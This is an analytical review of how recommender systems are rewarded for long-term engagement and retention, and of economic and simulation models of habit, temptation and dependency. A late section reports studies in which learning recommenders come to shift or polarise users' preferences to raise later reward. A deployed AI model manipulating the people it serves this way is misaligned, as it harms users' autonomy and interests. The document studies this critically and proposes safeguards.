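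In a live test on YouTube, the correction made no significant difference to watch time, but people viewed 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". A second correction, for the fact that YouTube recommends many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. They counted this as a better experience too, although they had treated more views as a sign of enjoyment in the first test. Neither test measured whether looking further ahead helps, because both groups in each test had the same reward and the same horizon.

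*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) examines how to rank videos for long-term engagement on YouTube's home page. The co-authors include Jim McFadden, who had helped explain in Arab News how YouTube used surveys. The existing home page ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement predicted for each. The team replaced that prediction with an estimate of engagement over a longer period, up to an undisclosed number of days, and kept the other predictions.

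Their main technical problem was that a home page shows a whole set of videos, called a slate. Even with 300 candidates and ten places, there are more than a billion billion possible slates, far too many to evaluate. Their method, SlateQ, gets around this by assuming that a viewer picks at most one video from the slate and that only the chosen video affects what happens next. The formula then becomes simple:

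Value of slate = Σ (chance of picking a video × long-term value of that video)

If a viewer has a 60% chance of picking a video worth 20 minutes in the long run and a 40% chance of picking one worth 50, the slate of recommendations is worth 32 minutes. To estimate a video's long-term value, the system adds the engagement it gets now to the expected value of the viewer's next home page. The system discounts that future value by the time between visits, so a visit three days later counts for less than one three hours later.

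The live test lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of YouTube's traffic. People who got the longer-horizon recommendations spent more time engaged per session than the control group, and the difference was significant throughout. In the invented example, policy Y gets ten minutes less than X on the first day, but the live test showed no such early loss. Ie and colleagues define a recommendation's long-term value to the user as long-term engagement. By that definition, a viewer who watches more has received more value, and no result of the experiment could have contradicted this.

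### Rewarding a quick return

Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period, or how soon they come back. Several Chinese systems include it directly in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes FeedRec, a system for the large online shop JD.com. Its reward combines clicks, how far people scroll, and a return score equal to a constant divided by the time until the next visit. If the constant is 1, someone who comes back the next day scores 1 and someone who takes five days scores 0.2. Zou, Song and colleagues justify this by saying that people use a system more often when they are satisfied with it.

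Zou and colleagues evaluated FeedRec using 17 days of logs from about 470,000 users, without a live test on shoppers. They estimated that users would have gone 3.9 days between visits with FeedRec, against 5.7 with the best competing method. A version trained only to shorten the return time even got more clicks per session (3.7) than a version trained on clicks (2.6). If that holds for real users, a company can seek return visits without giving up clicks. But 17 days is a short record when users typically stay away for five days at a time, and it can't show anything about dependency.

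The FeedRec paper also describes a simulation that assumed varied recommendations bring people back, and in it FeedRec learned to vary its recommendations. This is encouraging if variety brings real people back. But the method learns to use whatever brings users back, so if the simulated users had returned out of compulsion, it would presumably have learned to exploit that.

In *PrefRec*, a paper co-written by employees of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a model learns a reward from a "teacher" that repeatedly compares two stretches of user behaviour and picks the better one. Xue and colleagues suggest that people could do the comparing, since it takes no expertise. They say the teacher should prefer a user who visits more and more often to one who drifts away, because growing use shows that the user is satisfied.

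In the experiment, however, the teacher was a short program. For visiting frequency, it compared each gap between visits with that user's average gap. Someone who usually returned after ten hours but came back after two would get the top score of five. The logs covered about 100,000 users over several months. In offline estimates, PrefRec beat the best alternative by 55% on visiting frequency and 21% on session length. The paper's full title refers to "human preferences", but a script generated them, and nobody asked the users, who might have preferred a week with less activity.

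Kuaishou put a system of this kind into general use. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe retention as the ultimate goal and say that it reflects user satisfaction. The system doesn't choose videos itself. At each request, it chooses eight weights between 0 and 4 for a formula like the one that ranked videos A and B. The formula combines predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments, and the six highest-scoring videos go to the user. When the user leaves, a clock starts, and it stops when they open the app again. The training aims to make that gap as short as possible:

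Cost = T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the first visit, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. The discount factor is 0.95 from one visit to the next, so the system optimizes over roughly the next 20 visits. It doesn't discount within a visit, because otherwise the gap at the end of a long session would barely count.

Cai and colleagues needed several additions to make this work. Some people return quickly whatever they see, so training rewards the system when a user returns sooner than predicted. Return times are known only hours or days later, so training also rewards watch time and interactions. The live system gives equal weight to returning and to this immediate behaviour. Because very active users would otherwise dominate the data, the team trained separate policies for them and for less active users.

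In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, a basic version of the system that considered only the gap before the next visit had an average return time of 2.00 days. A version that looked several visits ahead averaged 1.96 days, and the full system averaged 1.89. Kuaishou then randomly split live users between the new system and a standard method for tuning weights. After 100 days, people with the new system were opening the app 0.45% more often than those with the standard method. Daily users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053%, and seven-day retention 0.063%.

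These percentages are small, but Kuaishou is very large. According to *KuaiRand* (2022), it had over 300 million daily users, who spent about 128 minutes a day on it, so 0.2% is about 600,000 people a day. *KuaiRand* also explains why such apps rely so much on viewing time. Videos in the main feed play automatically, so users don't click to show interest, and viewing time becomes an important sign of satisfaction.

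The separate policy for very active users matters most for the question of dependency. Kuaishou's engineers had an ordinary technical reason for it, but they trained it to bring the heaviest users back sooner, and the reward did not distinguish returns that were too soon. If any group on the app included many people who wanted to use it less, it was probably this one, and an inexpensive survey could have checked.

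### Standing in for the long term

Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour over a few weeks that predicts return visits, instead of rewarding the visits directly. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate. Some medical trials likewise measure blood pressure as a surrogate for heart attacks, which take years to appear.

"Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems" looks for surrogates, which are short-term behaviors that predict whether people will later visit a platform more often. Among people who all visited rarely at first, it compares those who later visited often with those who didn't. The candidate surrogates included the variety of topics a person watched, how often they repeated an item, how much of each item they finished, how many topics they kept returning to, and how soon they came back to particular pages. Adding the best predictors to the reward of a working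 recommender improved the long-term outcome in live experiments. An advantage of this method is that people can inspect the surrogates. Most parents would probably prefer a recommender that rewards variety to one that rewards watching until 2 a.m., even if both raise retention.

But the surrogates are only as good as the outcome they stand for. Wang and colleagues concede that defining a good long-term experience is an open research question, and they focus on one aspect of it, revisiting. They take more frequent visits as the sign of a better experience, writing "we imagine users will return to the platform more often". Most of the literature is less open about such assumptions. They also describe the surrogates as a way to "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns", which raises the possibility that a system could improve its results by changing what people want.

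*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* describes a Facebook model that estimates which creators would produce the most long-run value for users if Facebook showed their posts more to people who already enjoy them. The model adds up discounted value over time and learns from an A/B test. Facebook has used such models to rank its feed, so its public phrase "long-term value" has had at least some engineering behind it.

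### Spotify and the listening habit

Maystre and colleagues got the largest published effect by narrowing the question. They didn't try to predict a listener's whole relationship with Spotify, only whether the person would return to one particular podcast over 60 days. They argue that recommendations serve people in the long run by helping them form "item-level listening habits". For podcasts that the listener hasn't tried, the score is:

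Score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two later days. Counting the first day, its score is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A history series with a 5% chance and 12 later days scores 0.05 × 13 = 0.65, so it ranks higher, although a system that predicted only the next tap would pick the interviews. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a related Spotify paper, reports large differences in how many listeners stick with a show, even within a single category.

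In the first live test, Spotify gave each user one podcast recommendation in a banner. The two methods chose the same show for many people. Among the rest, those who got the long-term method's pick listened to the recommended show for 81% more minutes over the next 60 days than those who got the short-term method's pick. They also listened to it on 32% more days, though fewer of them tried it. The median was also more than 80% higher, so the result wasn't due to a few heavy listeners.

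A larger test ran for nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations on the home screen. By the eighth week, total podcast listening was up 1.7%, and 5.4% more users had found a show they listened to on at least three days and for at least two hours. The gains took weeks to build, and Maystre and colleagues warn that early measurements could badly underestimate them.

The Spotify paper describes forming habits as a goal, but it uses "habit" loosely. It measures the number of days on which someone returns to a show, which doesn't reveal whether a cue triggers the listening automatically. A person who looks forward to a new episode every Thursday would count, and so would someone who can't fall asleep without the app. Podcasts also differ from short videos in that a listener who has caught up has to wait for the next episode. The Spotify result is good evidence that long-term value and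 immediate appeal can diverge, but fairly weak evidence about feeds that never run out.

### Newer systems

Engineers have since applied reinforcement learning to generative recommenders such as OneRec, which produce a list of recommended items directly, much as a language model produces words. Engineers still have to choose what earns reward, so the new architecture doesn't determine the system's purpose.

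*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on YouTube's earlier method. Like that method, it learns only from records that another policy produced. Chen and colleagues corrected for the old policy's choice at one step and ignored the later ones, which made the estimates steadier but slightly biased. The newer method multiplies the corrections over several steps. As the title indicates, it optimizes over a session, so even in July 2026 a "long-term" objective could mean the rest of one visit.

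The word covers very different lengths of time in the earlier papers too:

| System | What earns reward | How far ahead it looks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Chen and colleagues | Activity such as watching | 4–10 hours | Live: watch time up 0.85%, with no change of horizon |
| YouTube, Ie and colleagues | Engagement | Undisclosed number of days | Live: more time per session |
| JD.com, Zou and colleagues | Clicks, scrolling, sooner return | About 10 recommendations | Offline estimates only |
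| Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues | Sooner return, watching, interactions | About 20 visits | Live: app opens up 0.45% |
| Spotify, Maystre and colleagues | Days of return to a show | 60 days | Live: podcast listening up 1.7% |

### What the formulas say about intent

The papers confirm a narrow version of the accusation for at least one company. Kuaishou's engineers deliberately built a recommender to bring people back sooner, tested it and launched it. They are also open about the commercial motive, writing that the number of daily users is the core value of a short-video app.

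Showing dependency would also require that some of the extra visits come from people who, on reflection, would rather use the app less, and that the makers want this or knowingly accept it. None of the rewards in the table includes users' own judgement of their use, so the live results can't establish the first condition. The papers offer little evidence on the second. Most of them assume that people who come back are satisfied, usually in a single sentence and without a test.

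The assumption that users return because they are satisfied is reasonable for most people, who tend to abandon services they dislike. But it could hold across a whole population and still fail for the heaviest users. If 95 of every 100 extra visits come from people who are glad to be back and five from people who had meant to stay away, retention will track satisfaction well on average, but the reward will be the same for all 100 visits. The papers look more like the work of engineers who assumed users were satisfied than like a plan to create dependency. That is a weaker defence for a company that trains on return visits for years without asking users whether they had meant to stay away.

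### When longer tests favoured restraint

Google's 2015 study examined how many advertisements people see, and Facebook ran a long test of sending people fewer notifications. Both companies put less pressure on users because they took a longer view.

The reasoning resembles the case for policy Y. An extra advertisement or alert may earn a click today, but if it leads people to ignore the next one, the resulting loss of clicks may not appear until after a short test has ended.

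Neither experiment tested how a feed ranks posts. They show that a company may send fewer alerts or show fewer advertisements when it considers long-term results, but not what it would do if this permanently reduced its revenue. They also suggest how alerts and advertisements could increase without anyone planning it. If short tests overstate their benefits, a team that relies on those tests will keep approving more of them, each time on apparently sound evidence.

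## Models of how engagement ranking could create dependency

A recommender rewarded for long-run use can increase that use by making the feed better or by making it harder to stop using. Economists and computer scientists have built models that distinguish between the two. The models show what would have to be true of people and of the business for an ordinary engagement target to produce dependency, even if nobody at the company wanted it. Because the users in these models are equations or simulations, the results don't show that a real app makes anyone dependent.

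### Rational addiction

Economists usually start from the model in Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, past use builds up a stock that changes how much a person wants to use now, and the stock fades with time. A person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it today leads them to use more later. This definition covers cocaine and cigarettes, but also jogging, religion and television. An addiction is harmful if the stock lowers the person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

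In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts plan ahead. They know that smoking today will make them want to smoke next year and will damage their health, and they smoke only if they think it is worth it despite these effects. News about long-term effects should therefore change how much they smoke now. As evidence, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that Americans were smoking 34% fewer cigarettes per person 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They conclude that most smokers had not been ignoring the future.

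Such a person is addicted but not dependent. They may regret the divorce or the war that started the addiction. But given the stock they already have, they are using as much as they think best, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them. If people used feeds this way, the case for regulating feeds would have to rest on misleading information or on harm to others.

### The same minutes from value or from habit

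A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why a company might not know which of the two it is increasing. Suppose a person's daily minutes on an app depend on a habit stock s:

Minutes today: x = a + b × s

Stock tomorrow = (1 − d) × s + x

Here a is how long the person would use the app with no history of using it, which stands for the value of the content. The number b is the strength of the habit, or how many minutes each unit of stock adds. Each day the stock loses a fraction d and gains that day's minutes. Use settles down when the gain equals the loss, so that x = d × s. Putting that into the first line gives:

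Long-run minutes = a ÷ (1 − b ÷ d)

With a = 20, b = 0.1 and d = 0.4, long-run use is 20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27 minutes a day. The company then considers two changes. One improves the videos and raises a to 30. The other keeps their quality the same but doubles b, the strength of the habit, to 0.2.

| Feed | Long-run minutes | Minutes on the first day after the change | Minutes on returning after a week away |
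|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 26.7 | 20.2 |
| More value (a = 30) | 40 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Stronger habit (b = 0.2) | 40 | 33.3 | 20.6 |

Both changes lead to 40 minutes, so a recommender rewarded for long-run minutes would earn the same reward from either. If strengthening habits were slightly easier than improving videos, the recommender would strengthen habits instead. With b at 0.21, for instance, long-run use rises to about 42 minutes.

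The middle column counts against the companies' argument that a longer view favours the user. On the first day, better videos add 10 minutes and the stronger habit adds fewer than 7, because habit takes time to build. A team running a one-day test would choose the better videos, while a system optimising over months would choose the stronger habit, with b at 0.21. Policy Z in the earlier example also got fewer minutes at first and more later. Whether a longer horizon helps users depends on what builds up slowly, since it discourages a feed that builds resentment but rewards one that builds habit.

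The last column shows that after a week away, when the stock has almost gone, people return to the better feed for 30 minutes and to the more habit-forming one for about 21. An easy check for a company would be to look at how long users spend on its feed when they come back from a holiday or a broken phone, although real people may also have a backlog of messages to catch up on. Even then, the company would have found a habit, which is not necessarily a dependency.

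The formula works only while b is smaller than d. Otherwise each day's use adds more to the stock than fading removes, and use keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it. Becker and Murphy call the tipping point in such a case an unstable steady state. Suppose b = 0.5, d = 0.4 and a = −20, which means someone with no history wouldn't open the app. A person with a stock of 200 watches for 80 minutes a day and stays at that level. With a stock of 220, they watch for 90 minutes, lose 88 units and gain 90, so their use slowly rises. With a stock of 180, their use gradually falls to zero.

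Becker and Murphy use this to explain how a temporary period of stress can leave someone permanently addicted, and why strong addictions tend to end abruptly. If feeds work the same way, a small change in ranking could greatly affect the few users near their tipping point while barely affecting most others. An A/B test could easily miss this because it normally reports an average over all users.

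### Adding a self-control problem

The main objection to rational addiction is that many addicts say they want to stop and then don't. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept the habit stock but changed how people weigh the future. Their users value a stream of benefits like this:

Value today = U₀ + β × (δU₁ + δ²U₂ + δ³U₃ + …)

U₀ is today's benefit, U₁ tomorrow's, and so on. δ is the ordinary discount factor, and a β below 1 further reduces the weight of everything in the future. Suppose β = 0.7, δ = 1, and an extra hour of scrolling gives 10 units of pleasure at once and 12 units of tiredness the next day. When a person plans for next Tuesday, both are in the future and are discounted equally, so the tiredness outweighs the pleasure and they plan to go to bed. On Tuesday night their preferences are the same, but the pleasure now counts in full and the tiredness counts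 for only 8.4 units, so they break their plan and scroll.

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish sophisticated people, who know they may not keep to their plans, from naive people, who expect to keep to them. Sophisticated people may pay to restrict their own choices. In one smoking study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. As a sign of naivety, Gruber and Köszegi cite high-school seniors who smoked. Of these, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those who said so had quit by then.

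Gruber and Köszegi also tested whether smokers look ahead. In US birth records, new mothers' smoking fell after states enacted a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. This rules out the idea that smokers ignore the future altogether, but it doesn't show whether they are rational addicts or have a self-control problem, because both groups would cut down in advance and the data were too imprecise to tell them apart. The distinction matters for policy because a tax on rational smokers should cover only the harm they do to others, whereas Gruber and Köszegi estimate that even a modest self-control problem raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

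The same difficulty arises with feeds. A company can't defend itself just by showing that people's use looks like a free choice. To infer dependency from logs of how often people open a feed and how long they spend on it, critics also need evidence of what those people had planned or would prefer.

### One more video

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the idea of a divided self to a single session on a feed. The company in its model sincerely wants to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

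Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one. The reflective side can decide whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive side. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly what will happen. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants, which fits the definition of dependency well.

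Three properties of the content matter. Value (v) is how much an item is worth to someone who still wants to watch. Span (q) is the chance, after each item, that they still want more. Moreishness (p) is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to continue. If W is what the person could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes, the averages for a session are:

Net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

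Items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the part of the session that the person wanted, and the second covers the overrun. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The person wants five items on average and gains 2 from each. If the company changes nothing except moreishness, this happens:

| Moreishness | Items watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
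| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

The company sees engagement rise steadily to about 15 items, by which point the visit is worth nothing to the user. Engagement then collapses because people suddenly delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

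But a session of 14 items could also come from content that people want more of. With no moreishness and a span of about 0.93, the user again watches 14 items on average but gains 28, so session length alone doesn't show whether a user gained 1 or 28.

Moreish content can also be good for people, as a gripping series may be. If value rises along with moreishness, users gain up to a point and lose beyond it. Kleinberg and colleagues also find that a company can safely rely on engagement if none of its content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. If value varies, engagement can be misleading even when users don't act on impulse, because a feed may favour a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

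The model assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts the overrun, so no one keeps visiting an app that leaves them worse off on average. Real users may not predict it correctly. Suppose moreishness is 0.95 but the user believes it is 0.5. They open the app expecting a gain of 9, then watch 24 items and lose 9. If they never learn, they will do the same tomorrow. Naive users could therefore be much worse off than anyone in the model, and the company would see no wave of deletions to warn it of the harm.

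Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out what kind of content it has. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they did. It could check whether longer sessions go with fewer visitors. It could also insert a suggestion to take a break. Someone who still wants to watch will ignore it, while someone kept there by impulse has a chance to leave, so many people leaving after these prompts would suggest moreish content. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it gives people fewer chances to reflect on whether to continue.

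These tests take little work compared with building a recommender. Kleinberg and colleagues thank YouTube's Cristos Goodrow for his feedback, so at least one senior person in the industry had seen the argument by 2022, although this doesn't show what YouTube did with it. The model leaves out the habit stock, as they acknowledge, so its users are no more hooked after a hundred sessions than after one.

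### Temptation and the alternatives

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models how a person chooses between items. Each item has an enrichment score for its lasting benefit and a temptation score for its instant appeal. The person picks whatever has the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include something outside the app.

Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.4 on enrichment and 0.6 on temptation. The numbers are again invented.

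| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Prank clip | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Going to bed | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |

If the app offers only the documentary, the user watches it and gains 8 points. When it adds the prank clip, the user picks that instead and gains 1. The extra option leaves the user 7 points worse off, whereas ordinary recommender theory assumes that an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that the loss has no upper limit in theory.

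The same model supports a defence that companies could make. If the user's alternative is a rival app instead of going to bed, and the app has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 8, its choice score is 4.8. The documentary now loses, and a recommender that offers only videos like it sends the user to the rival, where they get no enrichment. A cookery clip with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 scores 5.6 and wins. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best recommender picks the item that gives the user the most expected enrichment, given what they would otherwise choose, and so uses only as much temptation as it needs.

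This result assumes the recommender knows both scores for every option, including those outside the app, but real systems have to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues propose combining choices with ratings, because they assume people think harder about lasting benefit when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations, including some built on a public dataset of film ratings, their recommender gave users more enrichment than several systems that relied on behaviour alone. But the researchers' own model generated the users' choices, so the simulations can't show whether real people choose this way.

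### What competition does

Competition might make every app worse if a tempting rival can draw people away from a restrained app. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) examines when that happens. In its model, a company chooses how addictive to make a free service that earns money from attention. Making the service more addictive makes it less worth joining but makes each extra minute more appealing to someone who has already joined. Consumers see this and can refuse to join.

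Competition has two opposite effects. Consumers who have other services can more easily refuse a bad one, which encourages restraint. But each company can also take time from its rivals by making its service more addictive. Ichihashi and Kim show that the balance depends on how scarce attention is. When people have little time to spare, they would spend all of it on a single app even if it weren't addictive, so a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive. Two rivals would still have a reason to do so, because they compete for shares of that time. When people have plenty of time, a monopolist can increase their use until the service is barely worth having, and competition from a rival limits this.

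Under one of the paper's example formulas, a consumer with 0.6 units of attention faces an addictiveness of zero from a monopolist and about 0.07 from each of two competitors. With 1 unit of attention, the figures are about 0.31 for the monopolist and 0.16 for each competitor.

A monopolist that already has all of someone's spare time earns the same whether or not its service is addictive. Ichihashi and Kim get zero addictiveness in this case by assuming that the monopolist then does what is better for the consumer. They can drop this assumption if addictiveness costs money to build. If it costs enough, competition makes services more addictive however much time people have. The companies would then earn more if they all agreed on a limit, because each is spending money to take minutes that the others take back. An executive could sincerely want a less addictive product but be afraid to make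 the change before competitors do.

The result also depends on people using several apps. If each consumer could join only one, companies would compete to be chosen by making their services as good as possible. Most people with a smartphone can switch between TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in seconds, so the version with several apps seems closer to the market for feeds.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a legal limit on total daily use can make services less addictive because companies can no longer increase the total, though they still compete for the time allowed. Nobody in the model adopts a voluntary limit, even if everyone would gain from a general one, because one person's limit doesn't change how a company designs its app. This conclusion applies to limits meant to influence companies. People with self-control problems, which the model mostly leaves out, may still want a limit for their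 own sake.

The second remedy is to charge a fixed price. A company that earns the same however long a subscriber watches has no reason to degrade its service to gain minutes, and in the model it chooses an addictiveness of zero. This supports the view that Netflix has less reason than an advertising business to prolong viewing. Subscribers aren't necessarily better off, though, because the company may charge them most of what the better service is worth. In one case that Ichihashi and Kim work out, where a consumer's total time is fixed, consumers do better with free, somewhat addictive services.

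*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a competitor to Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content. The competitor's sessions get longer, but fewer people come back to start new ones. Although the competitor has become worse at attracting users, Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements to win back their time, and may end up with more use than before. Addictive content on one app can therefore harm that app's users while making another app modestly better for its users.

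### When breaks raise use

TikTok, Instagram and YouTube sell their users' attention, yet all three offer reminders to take a break. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) offers a commercial reason. It uses equations that ecologists apply to predators and prey, with app use as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. In this model, good recommendations make people return more often, but heavy use reduces their interest, and when interest runs low, use falls too. A break lets interest recover.

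In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, the effect of breaks depends on the pull of the recommendations (how strongly they speed up a person's return) and the decay (how quickly use would decline without them). Solving their equations for long-run use shows that breaks raise it only if the pull is more than twice the decay, so by this reasoning the most compelling apps have the most to gain from breaks. If the pull is four times the decay, use is highest when the app answers half of all requests with a break, and the person then turns to the app a third more often than without breaks. If the pull is only one and a half times the decay, any break reduces use.

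Yet the rate in these equations counts every time the person turns to the app, including when it suggests a break. Since half of the requests now lead to no video, the person watches a third fewer videos. This policy would benefit a company that wants more daily visits but hurt one that earns money from every video. This may be one reason platforms offer optional breaks but seldom impose them.

Saig and Rosenfeld's algorithm learns when to suggest breaks to each person. It beat simpler methods in tests on simulated users generated from two real datasets. Those users were built to tire of the app, and the tests don't establish whether real people do. The algorithm's goal is still long-term engagement. It would suggest a break to someone whose interest was flagging, but this goal wouldn't lead it to suggest one to someone who never tired of the app, even if that person badly wanted to stop.

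### Simulated addicts

Two recent studies simulate users who can become compulsive. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) includes both habitual users, who repeat whatever has been rewarding before, and goal-directed users, who think through the consequences. It also examines whether a recommender could predict overuse from its available measurements. In the simulations, the recommender significantly influenced whether users became addicted or used the service in a healthier way.

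*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models users who each act on a mix of habit and planning. In the model, short use of social media can turn into prolonged use, in some cases with a 50% chance, and prolonged use brings unpleasant after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. They called a user addicted if the user kept choosing short-term rewards over the best long-term plan, but they say this isn't a clinical diagnosis.

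Livella and colleagues modelled a recommender that only maximised engagement. Most users who found nearly all the content addictive became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. Few of either kind settled into moderate use. The researchers then added a second module that was rewarded when users avoided content and penalised when they stayed too long. Addiction fell, but many users gave up the service entirely, which no company would accept for long. The best results came from letting both modules learn from every interaction, which they report reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement.

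These simulations are useful for comparing designs, but they can't be used to estimate how common addiction is on real platforms. The researchers built the possibility of addiction into the simulated world, where one of the three available actions is labelled "Drug", and chose the proportion of addictive content. They also compared their design with a deliberately aggressive recommender. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are simplified and have no social interactions on the service, which is a large omission for social media.

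### A learner that changes its users

In most of these models, the company chooses among kinds of content and people respond according to fixed tendencies. In the habit-stock example, though, the recommender could raise b, the strength of the habit. A system that learns from long-run reward may come to favour sequences of videos that turn people into heavier users, even with no representation of "habit" and no instruction to create one.

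*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) examines learning systems that change the data they will later receive, as a recommender does when its choices alter what people like. A system optimized only for the next click has no incentive to change the user, because it gets no credit for later clicks. But Krueger and colleagues show in toy environments that adding an outer layer of learning, which selects among learning systems by their results, can restore the incentive.

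A company's launch process resembles such an outer layer. Suppose engineers try 50 versions of a ranking model, each trained to optimize only for the next click, and keep the version whose users are most active two months later. A version that happens to strengthen habits has a good chance of being chosen. The company would then be selecting for a long-run effect on its users, even though no model was trained to produce one. To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learning systems among different groups of users, so that no system benefits from the changes it has caused.

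Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call a related behaviour "user tampering". In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they simulate a recommender of political content whose recommendations shift users' opinions. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then satisfy them more reliably with content that suited their new views. A system rewarded only for the next click would not have benefited from doing this, because the gain came later.

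Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), propose testing for such effects before launch. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted change with one considered safe, such as how preferences would have developed without the recommender's interference, and penalise the recommender if the two differ too much. In their simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

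All three papers experiment on artificial users and study changes in preferences or opinions more than compulsive use. Their results apply to dependency only if ranking can also strengthen habits and the recommender can detect that effect. Long-horizon systems already in use cannot easily identify which video brought someone back, and a gradual change in habit strength would be even harder to trace. This difficulty offers some protection against a system learning to create dependency, but the protection will weaken as companies get better at measuring long-term effects.

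A recommender system can also have an incentive to change users without having a plan to do so. It increases a metric, and whether it intends the resulting change in users depends on how one defines intention.

### When dependency pays

The companies' main commercial argument that they don't want dependent users is that such users will eventually leave. In the models, this can make dependency unprofitable, but only if people really do leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restrained feed gets 40 minutes a day from each user and loses 1% of its users every month, while a more compulsive feed gets 60 minutes and loses 3%. The average user stays for 100 months with the first and about 33 with the second, so the restrained feed gets twice as many minutes over a user's lifetime. If the compulsive feed lost only 1.5% a month, it would get as many minutes as the restrained one, and at any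 lower rate it would get more.

In general, a feed that increases the time users spend by half benefits the platform as long as it increases the rate at which they leave by less than half. That rate might triple if people merely find the feed annoying, but hardly rise if they resent it and can't stop using it.

People also differ in what they would otherwise be doing. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a user whose time elsewhere was worth 1 per item would put up with an average of 10 unwanted items before giving up the app. Someone whose alternatives were half as good would put up with 25. Each unwanted item is a smaller loss to that person, but they lose far more time. A company that increased moreishness would drive away busy people and keep those with little else to do, who might include lonely teenagers and unemployed people. Its average session would get longer, which it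 might take as a sign that its users were happier unless it also counted the people who had left.

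## Experiments on feeds, autoplay and self-control

Habit and self-control problems can add the same amount of time to someone's social media use, but they respond differently to financial incentives and time limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used that difference to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems, without changing the feeds. Other researchers have changed the feeds, but they have mostly measured time spent, viewing choices or political opinions rather than whether people wanted to use the app less.

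### A bonus and a limit

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Participants installed an Android app that logged their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

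The researchers randomly offered a quarter of the participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a randomly chosen 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. If past use makes people want to use an app more, a temporary bonus should keep use down after the payments stop. The limits test for self-control problems, because people who expect to break their plans may choose to restrict themselves.

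The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. Over the next three weeks, participants in the bonus group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those without a bonus, and over the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, but the term covers more than cue-triggered use. The effect might also have lasted because people had lost touch with online friends or found other things to do.

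Participants predicted this persistence fairly accurately, but they seem to have taken little account of it when deciding how much to use their phones. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, so a planner of the kind Becker and Murphy describe would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. The paper's model implies that such a planner would have cut use by about 16 minutes a day during the wait. Participants cut it by about two minutes a day in the second half of that period.

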